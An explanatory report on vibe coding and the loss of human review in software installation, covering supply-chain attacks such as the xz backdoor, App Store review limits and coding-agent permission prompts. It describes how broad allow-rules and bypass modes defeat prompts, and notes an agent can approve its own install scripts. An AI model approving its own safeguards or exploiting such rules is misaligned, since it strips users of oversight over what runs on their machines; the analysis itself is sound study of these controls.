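# Trust in AI-generated code and the loss of human review when software is installed

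## How software gets onto a computer, and what vibe coding changed

Vibe coding is the practice of making software by describing it to an AI system and judging the result by running it, while reading little or none of the code. It spread through 2025 and 2026 together with coding agents, AI systems that write code, run commands, install packages and deploy programs. A person can now request a program in one sentence and have it running, on their own machine or in public, without anyone having read it. This worries people in software security because the older ways of keeping harmful software off computers relied at several points on a person who could inspect the software and refuse it.

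### From source code to a running program

Source code is the text of a program as programmers write and read it. Few programmers write all of a program's code themselves. They rely on packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other programs install by name. A package that a program needs to run is a dependency of that program. Packages have dependencies too, so a developer who asks for one package may receive many others that she never named. Each project lists its dependencies in a file called the manifest. In JavaScript projects the manifest is named package.json, and npm's *About packages and modules* defines a package as a file or directory that a package.json describes.

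Programmers publish packages to a registry, a public service where others can download them by name. JavaScript programmers mostly use npm, and Python programmers mostly use PyPI. A package manager, a program on the developer's computer, downloads the packages. When the developer types "npm install" and a name, the package manager looks the name up in the registry, downloads the package's current file and its dependencies, and adds the name to the manifest. SLSA's *Terminology*, part of an industry specification for protecting software from tampering on its way to users, treats the package name as the main security boundary, because people attach their expectations to the name while the file changes with every release.

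Some packages include install scripts, which are commands that run on the developer's computer during installation, before she has used the package. Several popular packages need these scripts to finish setting up. GitHub, which owns npm, explains that attackers put code that steals passwords and keys into install scripts so that they don't have to wait for somebody to run the package. For years npm ran these scripts by default, without the developer's approval. GitHub announced the end of that default in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), and the change took effect in July 2026 with the release that GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) describes. A developer now lists the scripts that are waiting, approves the packages she trusts and denies the rest, and npm records her decisions in the manifest.

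Once the developer has written her own code around the package, she has to combine it with her team's code. A team keeps its source code in a shared repository. To change it, a programmer submits a proposal, usually called a pull request, that shows the added and removed lines (the "diff"). In code review, another programmer reads the diff before anyone merges it into the shared version. Someone then deploys the finished program by putting it where its users can reach it, for example on a web server.

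Programs on personal laptops and phones often pass two more checks, code signing and app store review. With code signing, the publisher attaches a digital signature to the program, which lets the user's computer confirm who released the file and that nobody has altered it since. A malicious program can still carry a valid signature, because the signature is evidence only of origin. App stores, such as Apple's and Google's, examine programs under their own rules before listing them and can remove them later.

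### The people along the way

Four kinds of people handled software on this route: the author, the reviewer, the distributor and the person who installed it. SLSA lists real attacks by the stage at which they entered, which gives a fair idea of what each of the four could stop.

An author can leave out a dangerous function or reject a questionable dependency, but this doesn't protect users when the author is the attacker. SpySheriff, for example, was sold as protection against spyware but was itself malicious.

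Code review is partly meant to catch malicious changes by people with legitimate access. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with access to the repository pushed a change that redirected users' money to the contractor. According to the SLSA specification, a second person reading the change could have caught it. SLSA's two-party review rule requires two trusted people to agree to every change before it enters a protected version of the code. However, an organisation may let a trusted bot merge changes that two people have not reviewed. One of the specification's examples is Dependabot, a tool that updates dependencies automatically.

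The distributor controls what is released under a given name and can refuse or withdraw it. Attackers bypassed this control at Codecov, a maker of testing tools, by using leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location customers downloaded from directly. Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing as a defence against stolen credentials. A new release waits until one of the package's maintainers approves it with a second proof of identity. This stops impostors but does little against a malicious maintainer, because the person approving the release belongs to the project.

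The last person involved is whoever types the install command or presses the button. They can pick a different program or notice a suspicious name. The attacker who targeted users of Browserify, a popular JavaScript tool, uploaded a malicious package with a very similar name and relied on them not noticing the difference.

SLSA defines source, the start of the software supply chain, as material that people "directly authored or reviewed", so code that a model wrote and nobody read does not meet the definition.

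### What "vibe coding" means

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. The programmer Willison (2025) copied the post in full on his blog a few days later. Karpathy described giving in to the vibes and being able to "forget that the code even exists". He talked to his editor by voice and accepted every change it proposed. "I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote. He pasted error messages back without comment, and when the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. A year later, in a retrospective that gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces, he recalled that models had been so weak at the time that people would mostly use the method for fun.

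Within weeks, people were using "vibe coding" more broadly than its coiner had. By 19 March 2025, Willison (2025) was complaining in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people applied the term to any code written with AI help. His own test was whether anyone had reviewed the code. If a model wrote every line but the programmer had read it, tested it and could explain it to somebody else, Willison called that software development. A week later, Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) described vibe coding as a way for people who cannot code to make apps and websites. Collins Dictionary chose the term as its Word of the Year that November. Its definition, quoted by Kolirin (2025) in *‘Vibe coding’ named Collins Dictionary’s Word of the Year*, covers any use of AI, prompted in natural language, to help write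 code, whether or not anybody reads the result.

Programmers have tried to restore the distinction between vibe coding and AI-assisted programming with human review. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, objects that "vibe coding" has become a "suitcase term" for everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined process under human oversight. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, would reserve the term for software whose code nobody looks at. He proposes "agentic programming" for the work of professionals who let a model write all their code but still review it and care about its structure. Researchers also disagree. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, a review of the evidence, adopt Willison's boundary, while Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, include all programming done mainly through natural language,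 however much a human checks. Two statistics about "vibe coding" may therefore describe quite different people. The narrow sense is the useful one for studying the loss of review because it depends on whether a person read the code.

Even the narrow sense of vibe coding has no clear boundary. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (May 2026) admitted that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, including production code, which real users depend on. He said the agents had become reliable enough at routine work that he had stopped checking it, and that he felt guilty about this.

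### Professionals and non-programmers

Two groups of people work this way, and they have lost different things.

Professional developers use coding agents such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex in an editor or a terminal. They can read code, but they choose whether to spend the time and attention on it. Jha and colleagues sort the ways of working with an agent into six levels, according to what the agent may do without permission and what the human still approves. At the lowest level, the developer accepts or rejects each suggested line. Further up, she sees each set of changes as a diff. Above that, the agent runs commands and installs packages while she supervises and approves the risky steps. Higher still, she sees only the finished outcome. At the top, the agent starts tasks on its own, and people only set the policy and handle exceptions. The same product can run at several of these levels,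 depending on how its user sets it up. As an extreme case, Michels and colleagues cite the developer Peter Steinberger, who described running about a hundred Codex agents at once on a single codebase without stopping to read what they wrote.

The other group can program only a little or not at all. They describe what they want on a website such as Replit, Lovable or Bolt, which builds a working web application and runs it at an address others can visit. They see little of the packages involved. Replit's *Dependency Management* lists three ways to install one: the user can type the command, ask the platform's agent to do it, or run the app and let Replit detect and install whatever is missing. In the last case, nobody has asked for the package. Showing these users a diff would change little, since they could not judge it. Before 2025 most of them would have hired a programmer or bought a finished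 product, so they have lost the involvement of a professional rather than a habit of reviewing code themselves.

### One feature, installed twice

Suppose a sports club has a website written in JavaScript, and members want to download their invoices as PDF files.

A developer doing the job by hand first decides whether to use a package or write the PDF code from scratch. If she uses a package, she compares a few and chooses one, along with a version. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, describe this choice as a matter of engineering judgement, in which stability can conflict with security, and convenience with compatibility. She types the install command. If the package or anything it depends on has an install script, npm blocks the script until she approves it. She writes the code that turns an invoice into a PDF, tries it on her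 own machine, reads through her changes and opens a pull request. A colleague reads the diff, which includes a new line in the manifest with the package's name, and approves the merge. Someone then deploys the site.

With an agent, the club's treasurer types a sentence asking for PDF invoices. The agent reads the project, chooses a package, installs it and writes the code. It runs tests, fixes what fails, deploys the new version and reports that the feature is live. If an install script needs approval, an agent with unrestricted access to the terminal can run the approval command itself.

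Coding agents choose packages without being asked to. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 sixty programming tasks, three times each. The tasks asked for a feature and never mentioned a dependency. In 146 of the 180 runs, the agent added the package the researchers expected, and in 42 of those 146 it declared a version older than the latest release. Some of these choices were deliberate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the other model in the study, once looked up the newest release of a database connector and then picked a much older one "for predictability". A developer working by hand would have made that choice herself, or at least known about it.

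It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary projects. Singla and colleagues found 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents, and 45% of the changes were additions. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) used the same collection and found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a new dependency. Part of the gap may exist because Singla's team counted individual changes while Twist and Zhang counted pull requests, and a single pull request that sets up a project can add dozens of packages. Both studies describe agents from 2025, which were much less capable than those of late 2026.

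The table shows how many chances a person had to say no between the request and the live website. The middle column is for a professional whose agent asks permission before each command and who still has a colleague review the work.

| Chance to say no | By hand | Agent that asks first | Agent that works and deploys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use a package | Yes | No | No |
| Which package and version | Yes | No | No |
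| Running the install command | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allowing an install script | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading one's own change | Yes | Yes | No |
| A colleague's approval to merge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deployment | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **0** |

Before July 2026 the first total would have been six, because npm ran install scripts automatically. The treasurer can still try the finished page and have it taken down, but by then any install script has already run. A professional who lets the agent work alone and asks only for a pull request at the end keeps the last two chances, but these also come after the package has reached the machine the agent was using. The people who wrote and published the PDF package are the same in all three columns, unless they too have stopped reading their code.

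### The argument

The number of chances for harm doesn't by itself show how much harm occurs. The argument for worrying about lost review relies on four premises to connect the two. In its conclusion, "harmful" describes both software written to do damage and software whose mistakes let somebody else do damage.

1. Software used to pass people who could stop bad code, and who did stop it.
2. Vibe coding removes those people.
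3. Users treat what a model or a marketplace offers as safe, so they do not make up for the missing check themselves.
4. Nothing else, whether a program that inspects code, a barrier around what it can do or the threat of legal liability, catches what those people caught.

Therefore more harmful software gets installed.

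## What counts as human review, and how much of it installation ever had

The case against vibe coding begins with the claim that software used to pass through people who could stop bad code, and did. The seven chances to say no in the sports club example show only that such people existed. They would count a colleague who approves a pull request without opening it the same as one who reads every line. Testing the claim requires a definition of review that demands more than approval.

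### Four conditions

A person has reviewed a piece of software if she saw it, could understand it, attended to it and could have stopped it.

Seeing it means having the version that will run in front of her, in a form that shows what it does, usually the source code or the diff. A name, an icon or a description isn't enough, and neither is last month's version. Understanding it means having the skill to recognise the harm in question. A lawyer checking licences and an engineer checking how the program stores passwords can read the same file and each miss what the other would catch, so it matters what somebody reviewed the software for. Attending to it means examining it for long enough to notice something. Being able to stop it means she can refuse before the damage happens and refusing is a real option. A junior programmer whose boss overrules every objection doesn't have that power.

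Attention is the hardest of these to prove afterwards. A company can prove that its reviewers had access to the diff, knew the programming language and held a veto. Its logs record who clicked "approve" and when, but not whether that person read the diff. SLSA's two-party rule has the same limit, since an organisation can enforce two approvals but can't ensure that either reviewer reads the code carefully.

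People mistake approval, testing and automated scanning for human review. Approval is the decision to let something go ahead, and a manager can approve a release she has never opened. Testing means running the software and comparing what it does with what it should do. It finds mistakes in the situations the tester thought to try. If the club's treasurer clicks around the new invoice page, he may notice a wrong total, but he probably won't notice that a visitor can download other members' invoices by changing a number in the web address. A scanner is a program that searches software for known malicious code or suspicious behaviour. It can check every file and block a release, but this isn't human review, because no person has examined or understood the software.

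### Hard cases

The table applies the four conditions to five common situations.

| Situation | Sees it | Can understand it | Attends to it | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking through an installer | No | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Running a script from a website unread | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Approving a 3,000-line change in ten minutes | Yes | Yes | To a small part | Yes |
| Reading an agent's plan but not its code | Only the plan | Yes, the plan | Yes, to the plan | Yes |
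| Packaging a program for a Linux distribution | Yes | Mostly | To some of it | Yes |

Everyone listed in the table can stop the software. Giving them that power takes only a button, which may be why people so easily mistake approval for review.

Someone clicking through an installer sees a product name, a publisher and a licence agreement. She may also have made a sensible check, such as confirming that she downloaded the file from the maker's own website. That helps her judge where the program came from, but not what it contains.

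Programmers often install tools with a one-line command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. The person pasting the command could open the script first and can often understand it, but they skip it because they trust the website. Reading the script in a browser first gives less protection than it seems to, because a server can send one script to the browser and a different one to the command.

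SmartBear, a company that sells code review tools, studied reviews at Cisco in 2006 and advised reading no more than about 300 lines an hour. At that speed, a 3,000-line change takes ten hours to review. A reviewer who approves it in ten minutes has probably read the summary and looked at a few files. If she chose the files that handle passwords and payments, and the manifest with its new dependencies, she did review those, but she approved the remaining lines without reading them.

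Reading a plan is harder to classify as human review. Many coding agents can write out a plan before they start, and a person who reads it can reject a bad package or a foolish design. But she has reviewed only a proposal, and she won't know if the code departs from it, by mistake or otherwise. People who can't program have no good way round this, because they can judge only the plain-English plan and not the software itself.

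A Linux distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, is an operating system together with thousands of programs that its maintainers have prepared. A maintainer takes a release from a program's developers, builds it, adapts it and publishes it under the distribution's signature. Maintainers have the source code, usually have the skill to read it, and can refuse a release. They mostly check whether the program builds, whether its licence allows distribution and whether it works with everything else. A new version of a large program can change tens of thousands of lines, and few maintainers read them all. Of the five people in the table, the maintainer still comes closest to reviewing what others will install.

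### What people checked before AI

Much of the historical evidence goes against the claim. On npm and PyPI, nobody at the registry reads a new package before it goes public. Anyone with an account can upload one, and others can install it within minutes. The registries' main control is removing malware after a scanner or an outside researcher finds it, by which time some people have already installed it. So for the packages inside most modern programs, the distributor never did the review that vibe coding might remove.

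The people installing software didn't do much checking either. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the screen that Android phones then showed before every installation, which listed what the app could access, such as contacts or text messages. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others in a laboratory. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions while installing an app, and 42% of the laboratory group didn't know the list existed. Of the people surveyed online, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The laboratory group was small and knew it was being observed, though being observed should have made its members more careful if anything. A permission list also only summarizes what an app may access, so even the 17% who paid attention to it weren't checking the software itself.

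In the same study, however, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a particular occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation. A minority like that can protect other people by leaving bad ratings or complaining in public. Most users never read any code or permission list, which was reasonable as long as a few competent people were looking at the same program and would warn others about problems.

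### The xz backdoor

The clearest test of that arrangement came in 2024 with xz, a small compression tool included in nearly every Linux system. One unpaid developer had maintained it for years. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, published version 5.6.0 with a backdoor hidden in it. On some systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

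Jia Tan hid the malicious code from reviewers by putting it in files that looked like damaged samples for testing the compression, which are meaningless to a human reader. He put the instructions for extracting it in a build script that he added to the release archive but left out of the public repository, so anyone reading the repository, where people normally look, did not see what the distributions would build. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor because it did nothing for people without the key. Maintainers at Debian, Fedora and other distributions took the new version into their development editions through the usual channels.

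Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who worked on the database PostgreSQL, found it while measuring the database's speed on a machine running Debian's development edition. He said afterwards that he had come across it by accident. He noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should, and he remembered some odd error messages involving xz from a few weeks before. He traced the delay to xz, worked out what the release archive was doing and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first bad release. The distributions quickly withdrew the bad releases, before they had reached the stable editions that most servers run.

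People cite the xz backdoor on both sides. It passed through an author, a co-maintainer and several teams of distribution maintainers without any of them stopping it, which is evidence against the idea that installation used to have working human checks. But a person did catch it, because he understood the system, was curious about a half-second delay and could inspect what was running on his own machine. He had no gatekeeping role, and the backdoor was already installed when he found it.

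Few people checked software when they installed it, so the premise overstates what is being lost. Protection came largely from a small number of people who examined widely shared software, often after its release, and whose discoveries helped everyone else who used it. Vibe coding still gives some reason to worry, because it can produce software that nobody else uses. Millions of people had the same xz, so one curious engineer was enough to protect them. An app that a model writes for one sports club has no users elsewhere who might notice a problem. The packages inside it are still shared, so they keep the old protection as long as somebody continues to examine them.

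### Apple's App Store

The premise holds up best on the iPhone. In most of the world, Apple's App Store is the only ordinary way to install an app on an iPhone. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app, and Apple also scans each one for malware. In the European Union and Japan, developers can use other marketplaces, though Apple still applies some of its rules to those apps. App Store review covers updates as well as new apps. Friedman (2026), in *The App Store review process needs fixing*, considers this excessive for developers with a decade of approved releases.

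Apple's reviewers can block an app, but they have a limited view of what is in it. Developers submit a compiled program, and the reviewer judges it largely by using it, so Apple requires a working demo account, servers that are running during the review and a specific description of every new feature. Rule 2.3.1 forbids "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features", but a dishonest developer can still hide them. *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Friedman's explanation that many apps take their content and features from servers the developer controls, so an app can behave differently the day after its approval.

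This happened on a large scale in 2026. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes WIRED's Matt Burgess on a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps that posed as language tutors, workout coaches and the like. After installation, each app contacted a server, which selected either the innocent version or a tool for making explicit images from uploaded photos. One apparent trigger for the tool was arriving through a particular advertisement, which a reviewer would not have done. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week, in both Apple's and Google's stores.

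Apple revised its guidelines on 16 October 2026. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) says the change followed a year of reports about harmful apps getting past the rules. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a new rule, 2.5.19, deals with such "bait-and-switch" apps. Apple concedes that its rules already banned these apps, and Tsai argues that App Review cannot defend against an app that changes after approval, however the guidelines are worded. He is right about the inspection, because nobody can examine behaviour that a server hasn't switched on yet. Clearer rules may still help Apple punish developers afterwards. Rijo reports that 193,000 developer accounts were terminated in the previous year.

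### The dispute over vibe coding apps

Guideline 2.5.2 is Apple's main attempt to keep the app on the phone the same as the one its reviewers saw. Apps must be "self-contained in their bundles" and may not download or run code that adds or changes features. Apple makes a limited exception for apps that teach programming, if the user can view and edit all the source code. Apple's licence agreement with developers is a little looser, allowing downloaded code as long as it doesn't change the app's primary purpose.

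Vibe coding apps for the iPhone generate new software on request and display it to the user, which puts them in conflict with this rule. In March 2026 The Information reported that Apple was blocking updates to two of them, Replit and Vibecode. According to Johnivan (2026), in *The Hidden Problem With 'Vibe Coding' Apps on Apple's App Store*, Apple said it objected only to apps that change what they do after their initial review, not to vibe coding itself. Apple wanted Replit to open the apps it generated in an outside browser instead of inside its own app, and Vibecode to stop generating software for Apple devices, according to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps*.

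Replit replied that its previews were only web pages. The generated program ran on a separate virtual machine, and the phone displayed the result in a web view, a browser window inside an app. The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates* compares this to opening a link in a social media app, which Apple permits. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later denied that the app downloaded new code after approval, called Apple's justification a lie and said he would prove it in court, according to iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026).

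A third app, Anything, fared worst. It entered the store in November 2025, and its co-founder, Dhruv Amin, says people used it to publish thousands of apps there. Apple began blocking its updates in December. MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026) recounts that Amin submitted a version that opened previews in a web browser, and that Apple rejected it and removed the app on 26 March. The rejection is hard to reconcile with Apple's treatment of Replit, which Apple reportedly wanted to move its previews to a browser. In 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps*, the developers say that they tried four technical approaches and that Apple rejected each one.

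The app Anything returned to the App Store on 3 April but was gone again by 6 April, when AppleInsider's *Vibe coding app's victory lap cut very short by the App Store* reported that a direct link to it no longer worked. According to the company's account in AIChief's *How vibe coding app Anything is mounting a comeback*, Apple had worried in March that the app could download malicious code, and that somebody might build a harmful app, install it outside the store and then claim that it had passed App Review. By the same account, the second removal followed a different objection, that Anything could not market itself as an "app maker".

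Critics suspect that Apple was protecting its business. Apple makes Xcode, the standard tool for building iPhone apps, which now includes AI features from Anthropic and OpenAI. Web apps built with Replit don't need the App Store. Vercel's v0, a similar product, kept publishing updates throughout. In *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, Tsai (2026) asks why Apple had approved these apps and blocked only their updates if the rule was long-standing.

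Apple's demand that previews open in an outside browser serves its stated purpose, because it takes unreviewed software out of a reviewed app. Its demand that Vibecode stop making software for Apple devices looks more like protection for Xcode, although there is a safety argument for that too, since an installed app can ask for access to more of the phone than a web page can. The strongest evidence against Apple is that it treated similar products differently, but that could also be the result of different reviewers making inconsistent decisions, which developers complained about long before vibe coding.

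By the end of April Lovable, another rival, had its app approved. On 15 May Replit released its first update in four months, and Masad said that Replit and Apple had "worked things out". AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026) notes that neither company explained whether Replit had changed its previews. After Anything was removed a second time, its developers began taking orders for apps by text message, building them in the cloud and planning a desktop program for previews. Apple thus allows at least some vibe coding apps on the iPhone, but it has not said publicly how it decides which ones.

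### Has an app made on the phone bypassed review?

Apple's reviewers examined Replit's app, but they could not have examined what users would later ask it to make. Nobody has reviewed the generated app yet, and the user who asked for it probably hasn't read its code either. Whether it has *bypassed* review depends on whether it would otherwise have been reviewed, which depends on where it goes next.

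Software that stays a web page hasn't skipped any review, because Safari opens millions of pages that Apple has never looked at. Apple's guidelines recommend the open web to developers who dislike the store's rules. Apple also allows some unreviewed software inside approved apps. Rule 4.7 permits mini apps and games written in web languages if the host app's developer takes responsibility for them, provides an index of them and doesn't give them access to the phone's functions without Apple's permission. The last condition protects users without anyone reading the code, because it limits what the code can access.

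The user may instead install the app on her own phone as a private program. No reviewer sees it, but people could do this before vibe coding, and Apple suggests Xcode to people who only want to show an app to family and friends. Most people who installed apps this way could program, so they understood what they had written. With vibe coding, people who can't program can do the same, and the app's author often doesn't understand its code. Apple's exception for educational apps has the same weakness. Under it, visible source code takes the place of Apple's review, which works for a programming student but does little for somebody who chose vibe coding to avoid reading code.

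If the user submits the app to the App Store, Apple reviews it like any other. The thousands of apps that Anything's customers published there went through this review and added to the reviewers' work.

### The load on the reviewers

Apple said at its developer conference in June 2026 that developers were submitting more than 1,000 apps an hour (Burkhardt, 2026, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*). Submissions had doubled that year, according to *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* (Mehrotra, 2026). In October Apple gave a higher figure, an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous twelve weeks, or 2,250 an hour. The October figure includes updates, but the June one may not.

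Apple gave the October figure in reply to complaints from games studios, which Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) collected. Several small and mid-sized studios said that approvals that used to take a day or two were in some cases taking several weeks. They spoke anonymously and had an interest in faster approvals, but they reported no similar slowdown at Google's store. Apple put the average review at 1.5 days, and at 14 hours for minor updates. It also said that it was giving priority to updates of existing apps and that some new apps needed extra scrutiny. Both accounts can be true, because the average can be low even if a minority of new apps wait a long time.

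For safety, the time a person spends on each app matters more than the length of the queue. At its 2021 trial against the games company Epic, Apple described a team of about 500 reviewers handling some 100,000 submissions a week, which allows roughly twelve minutes for each in a forty-hour week. With 378,000 submissions a week, the same team would have about three minutes for each. Apple may have hired more reviewers since, and it told Mobilegamer.biz that it had expanded its use of automation, so the time per app could be higher for those a person still examines. Some studios believe automation has already handled their submissions, citing generic template replies and rejections that seemed to overlook the test accounts and notes they had supplied.

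Reviewers also spend some of that time on matters other than harm. Caddora's *17 App Store and Google Play rejections in three months* (2026) lists every refusal that one developer who builds apps with AI tools received between August and November 2026. Thirteen came from Apple, and seven of those concerned the name, wording or pictures of the store listing. One developer's record can't show how Apple's reviewers divide their time overall, but it fits a process that is better at checking what an app displays than at finding out what it will do later.

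## Permission prompts and why people approve almost everything

Apple's reviewers may have only minutes for each app, but a developer whose coding agent asks before acting often decides in seconds. She may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the sports club example, the agent that asks first gave its user five chances to say no. Most of them were permission prompts, including those for the install command and the install script. These prompts protect the club only if the user reads them and can tell from them what is about to happen.

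### What a prompt shows

In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code runs read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder, without asking. It asks permission before most actions that edit files, run other commands or use the network. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent is about to run a project's tests, and the prompt shows a short description, the exact command ("npm test") and four answers. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop further prompts for commands that begin the same way, approve it and hand later decisions to an automated check, or refuse.

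OpenAI's agent, Codex, runs by default in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or send. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex normally has no network access and can usually touch only the current project. It asks for permission when it needs to go beyond these limits.

In both products, the user mostly sees a command and has to work out its effects herself. A request to install a package shows the package's name but none of its code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file setup.py contains.

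### Turning the prompts off

When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a command, this saves a rule in the project's settings that applies to every later session in that project. Users can also write rules by hand to allow certain commands, forbid them or always require a prompt. An asterisk in a rule stands for any text. A rule allowing `git log *` lets the agent read the project's history, while one allowing `git *` lets it run every git command, including those that overwrite other people's work.

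She can also start the agent in bypass mode, which removes nearly all the prompts. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage, and the option's name includes the words "dangerously skip permissions". OpenAI's equivalent for Codex turns off both the approvals and the sandbox. Developers call this "YOLO mode".

A rule that allows any Python command removes almost as much protection as bypass mode, even though it looks like a compromise between these extremes. Python runs scripts, and a script can delete files, read saved passwords, send data over the internet or start any other program. The rule checks only that the command begins with "python", so an agent can write a script that does any of these things and run it without a prompt. Forbidding the usual delete command doesn't stop a script from deleting files another way. Rules for Node, which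 runs JavaScript, have the same problem.

People often add such rules for convenience. The documentation of Apache Magpie, an open-source project with a tool for auditing these settings, warns that each rule is easy to add for a short-lived reason. The rule then remains after the reason has gone.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python or Node. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote rules made them broad. 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

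Outside evidence supports this, though the rates are lower. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. Of these, 14.5% allowed any Python command, 22.2% allowed the delete command on any file, and only 1.1% forbade anything. Developers normally keep these files private, so the sample may overrepresent careless ones. OpenAI found that "a sizable minority" of its own staff allowed every command that began with "python".

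UpGuard also worried that 29% of the files allowed any use of "find", a search tool that can also delete files and run other programs. Claude Code now asks before using "find" to do either, even if a rule allows it. Anthropic can't fix the Python rule in the same way, because Python is meant to run arbitrary programs.

Anthropic has since moved most users away from permission prompts, so the figures on human approval describe a safeguard it has largely abandoned. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans started in auto mode, which is now the default on every plan. In this mode, a second AI model checks risky actions instead of the user.

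### What a 97% approval rate proves

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber concluded from the 93% figure that the person approving actions "is not functioning as a meaningful safety control".

The approval rate cannot show how well a reviewer catches harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one harmful request on average.

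Harmful requests are probably much rarer than 3%. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it examines, and nobody takes that rate as evidence that it is failing to check them properly. When Anthropic ran its own check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, the check blocked 0.4%. If harmful requests are that rare, people must be refusing many requests for other reasons, such as a command that doesn't fit the task.

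The approval rate also leaves out the users who care least about prompts, because a session in bypass mode produces hardly any prompts. It is also unclear why the rate rose between March and August. People may have become less careful, the models may have made fewer foolish requests, or the mix of users may have changed. To find out whether people read the prompts, researchers would have to show them one they should refuse.

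### The swapped-command experiment

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

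Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated check behind auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they refused.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the person and the machine to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the machine alone.

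The testers also got worse as the session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start, before the session could have tired them, so something else must explain most of the approvals.

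The setting is one possible explanation. The testers were working on somebody else's code, with none of their own files or passwords at risk, and were presumably keen to finish the job. A tester who noticed the command might reasonably have thought it could do no harm in a test environment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found similar reasoning among developers outside the experiment, with 82.2% of those surveyed saying they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Being evaluated would have made the testers more careful, but they didn't know that their answers to prompts mattered.

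Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing human approval with its own product. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers would stop a dangerous command aimed at their own work. The true rate could be much higher, but it would have to be more than six times higher to match the automated check on these commands.

People have done better in smaller experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, from an agent handling email, documents and purchases. The 20 people who saw a conventional short prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of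 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

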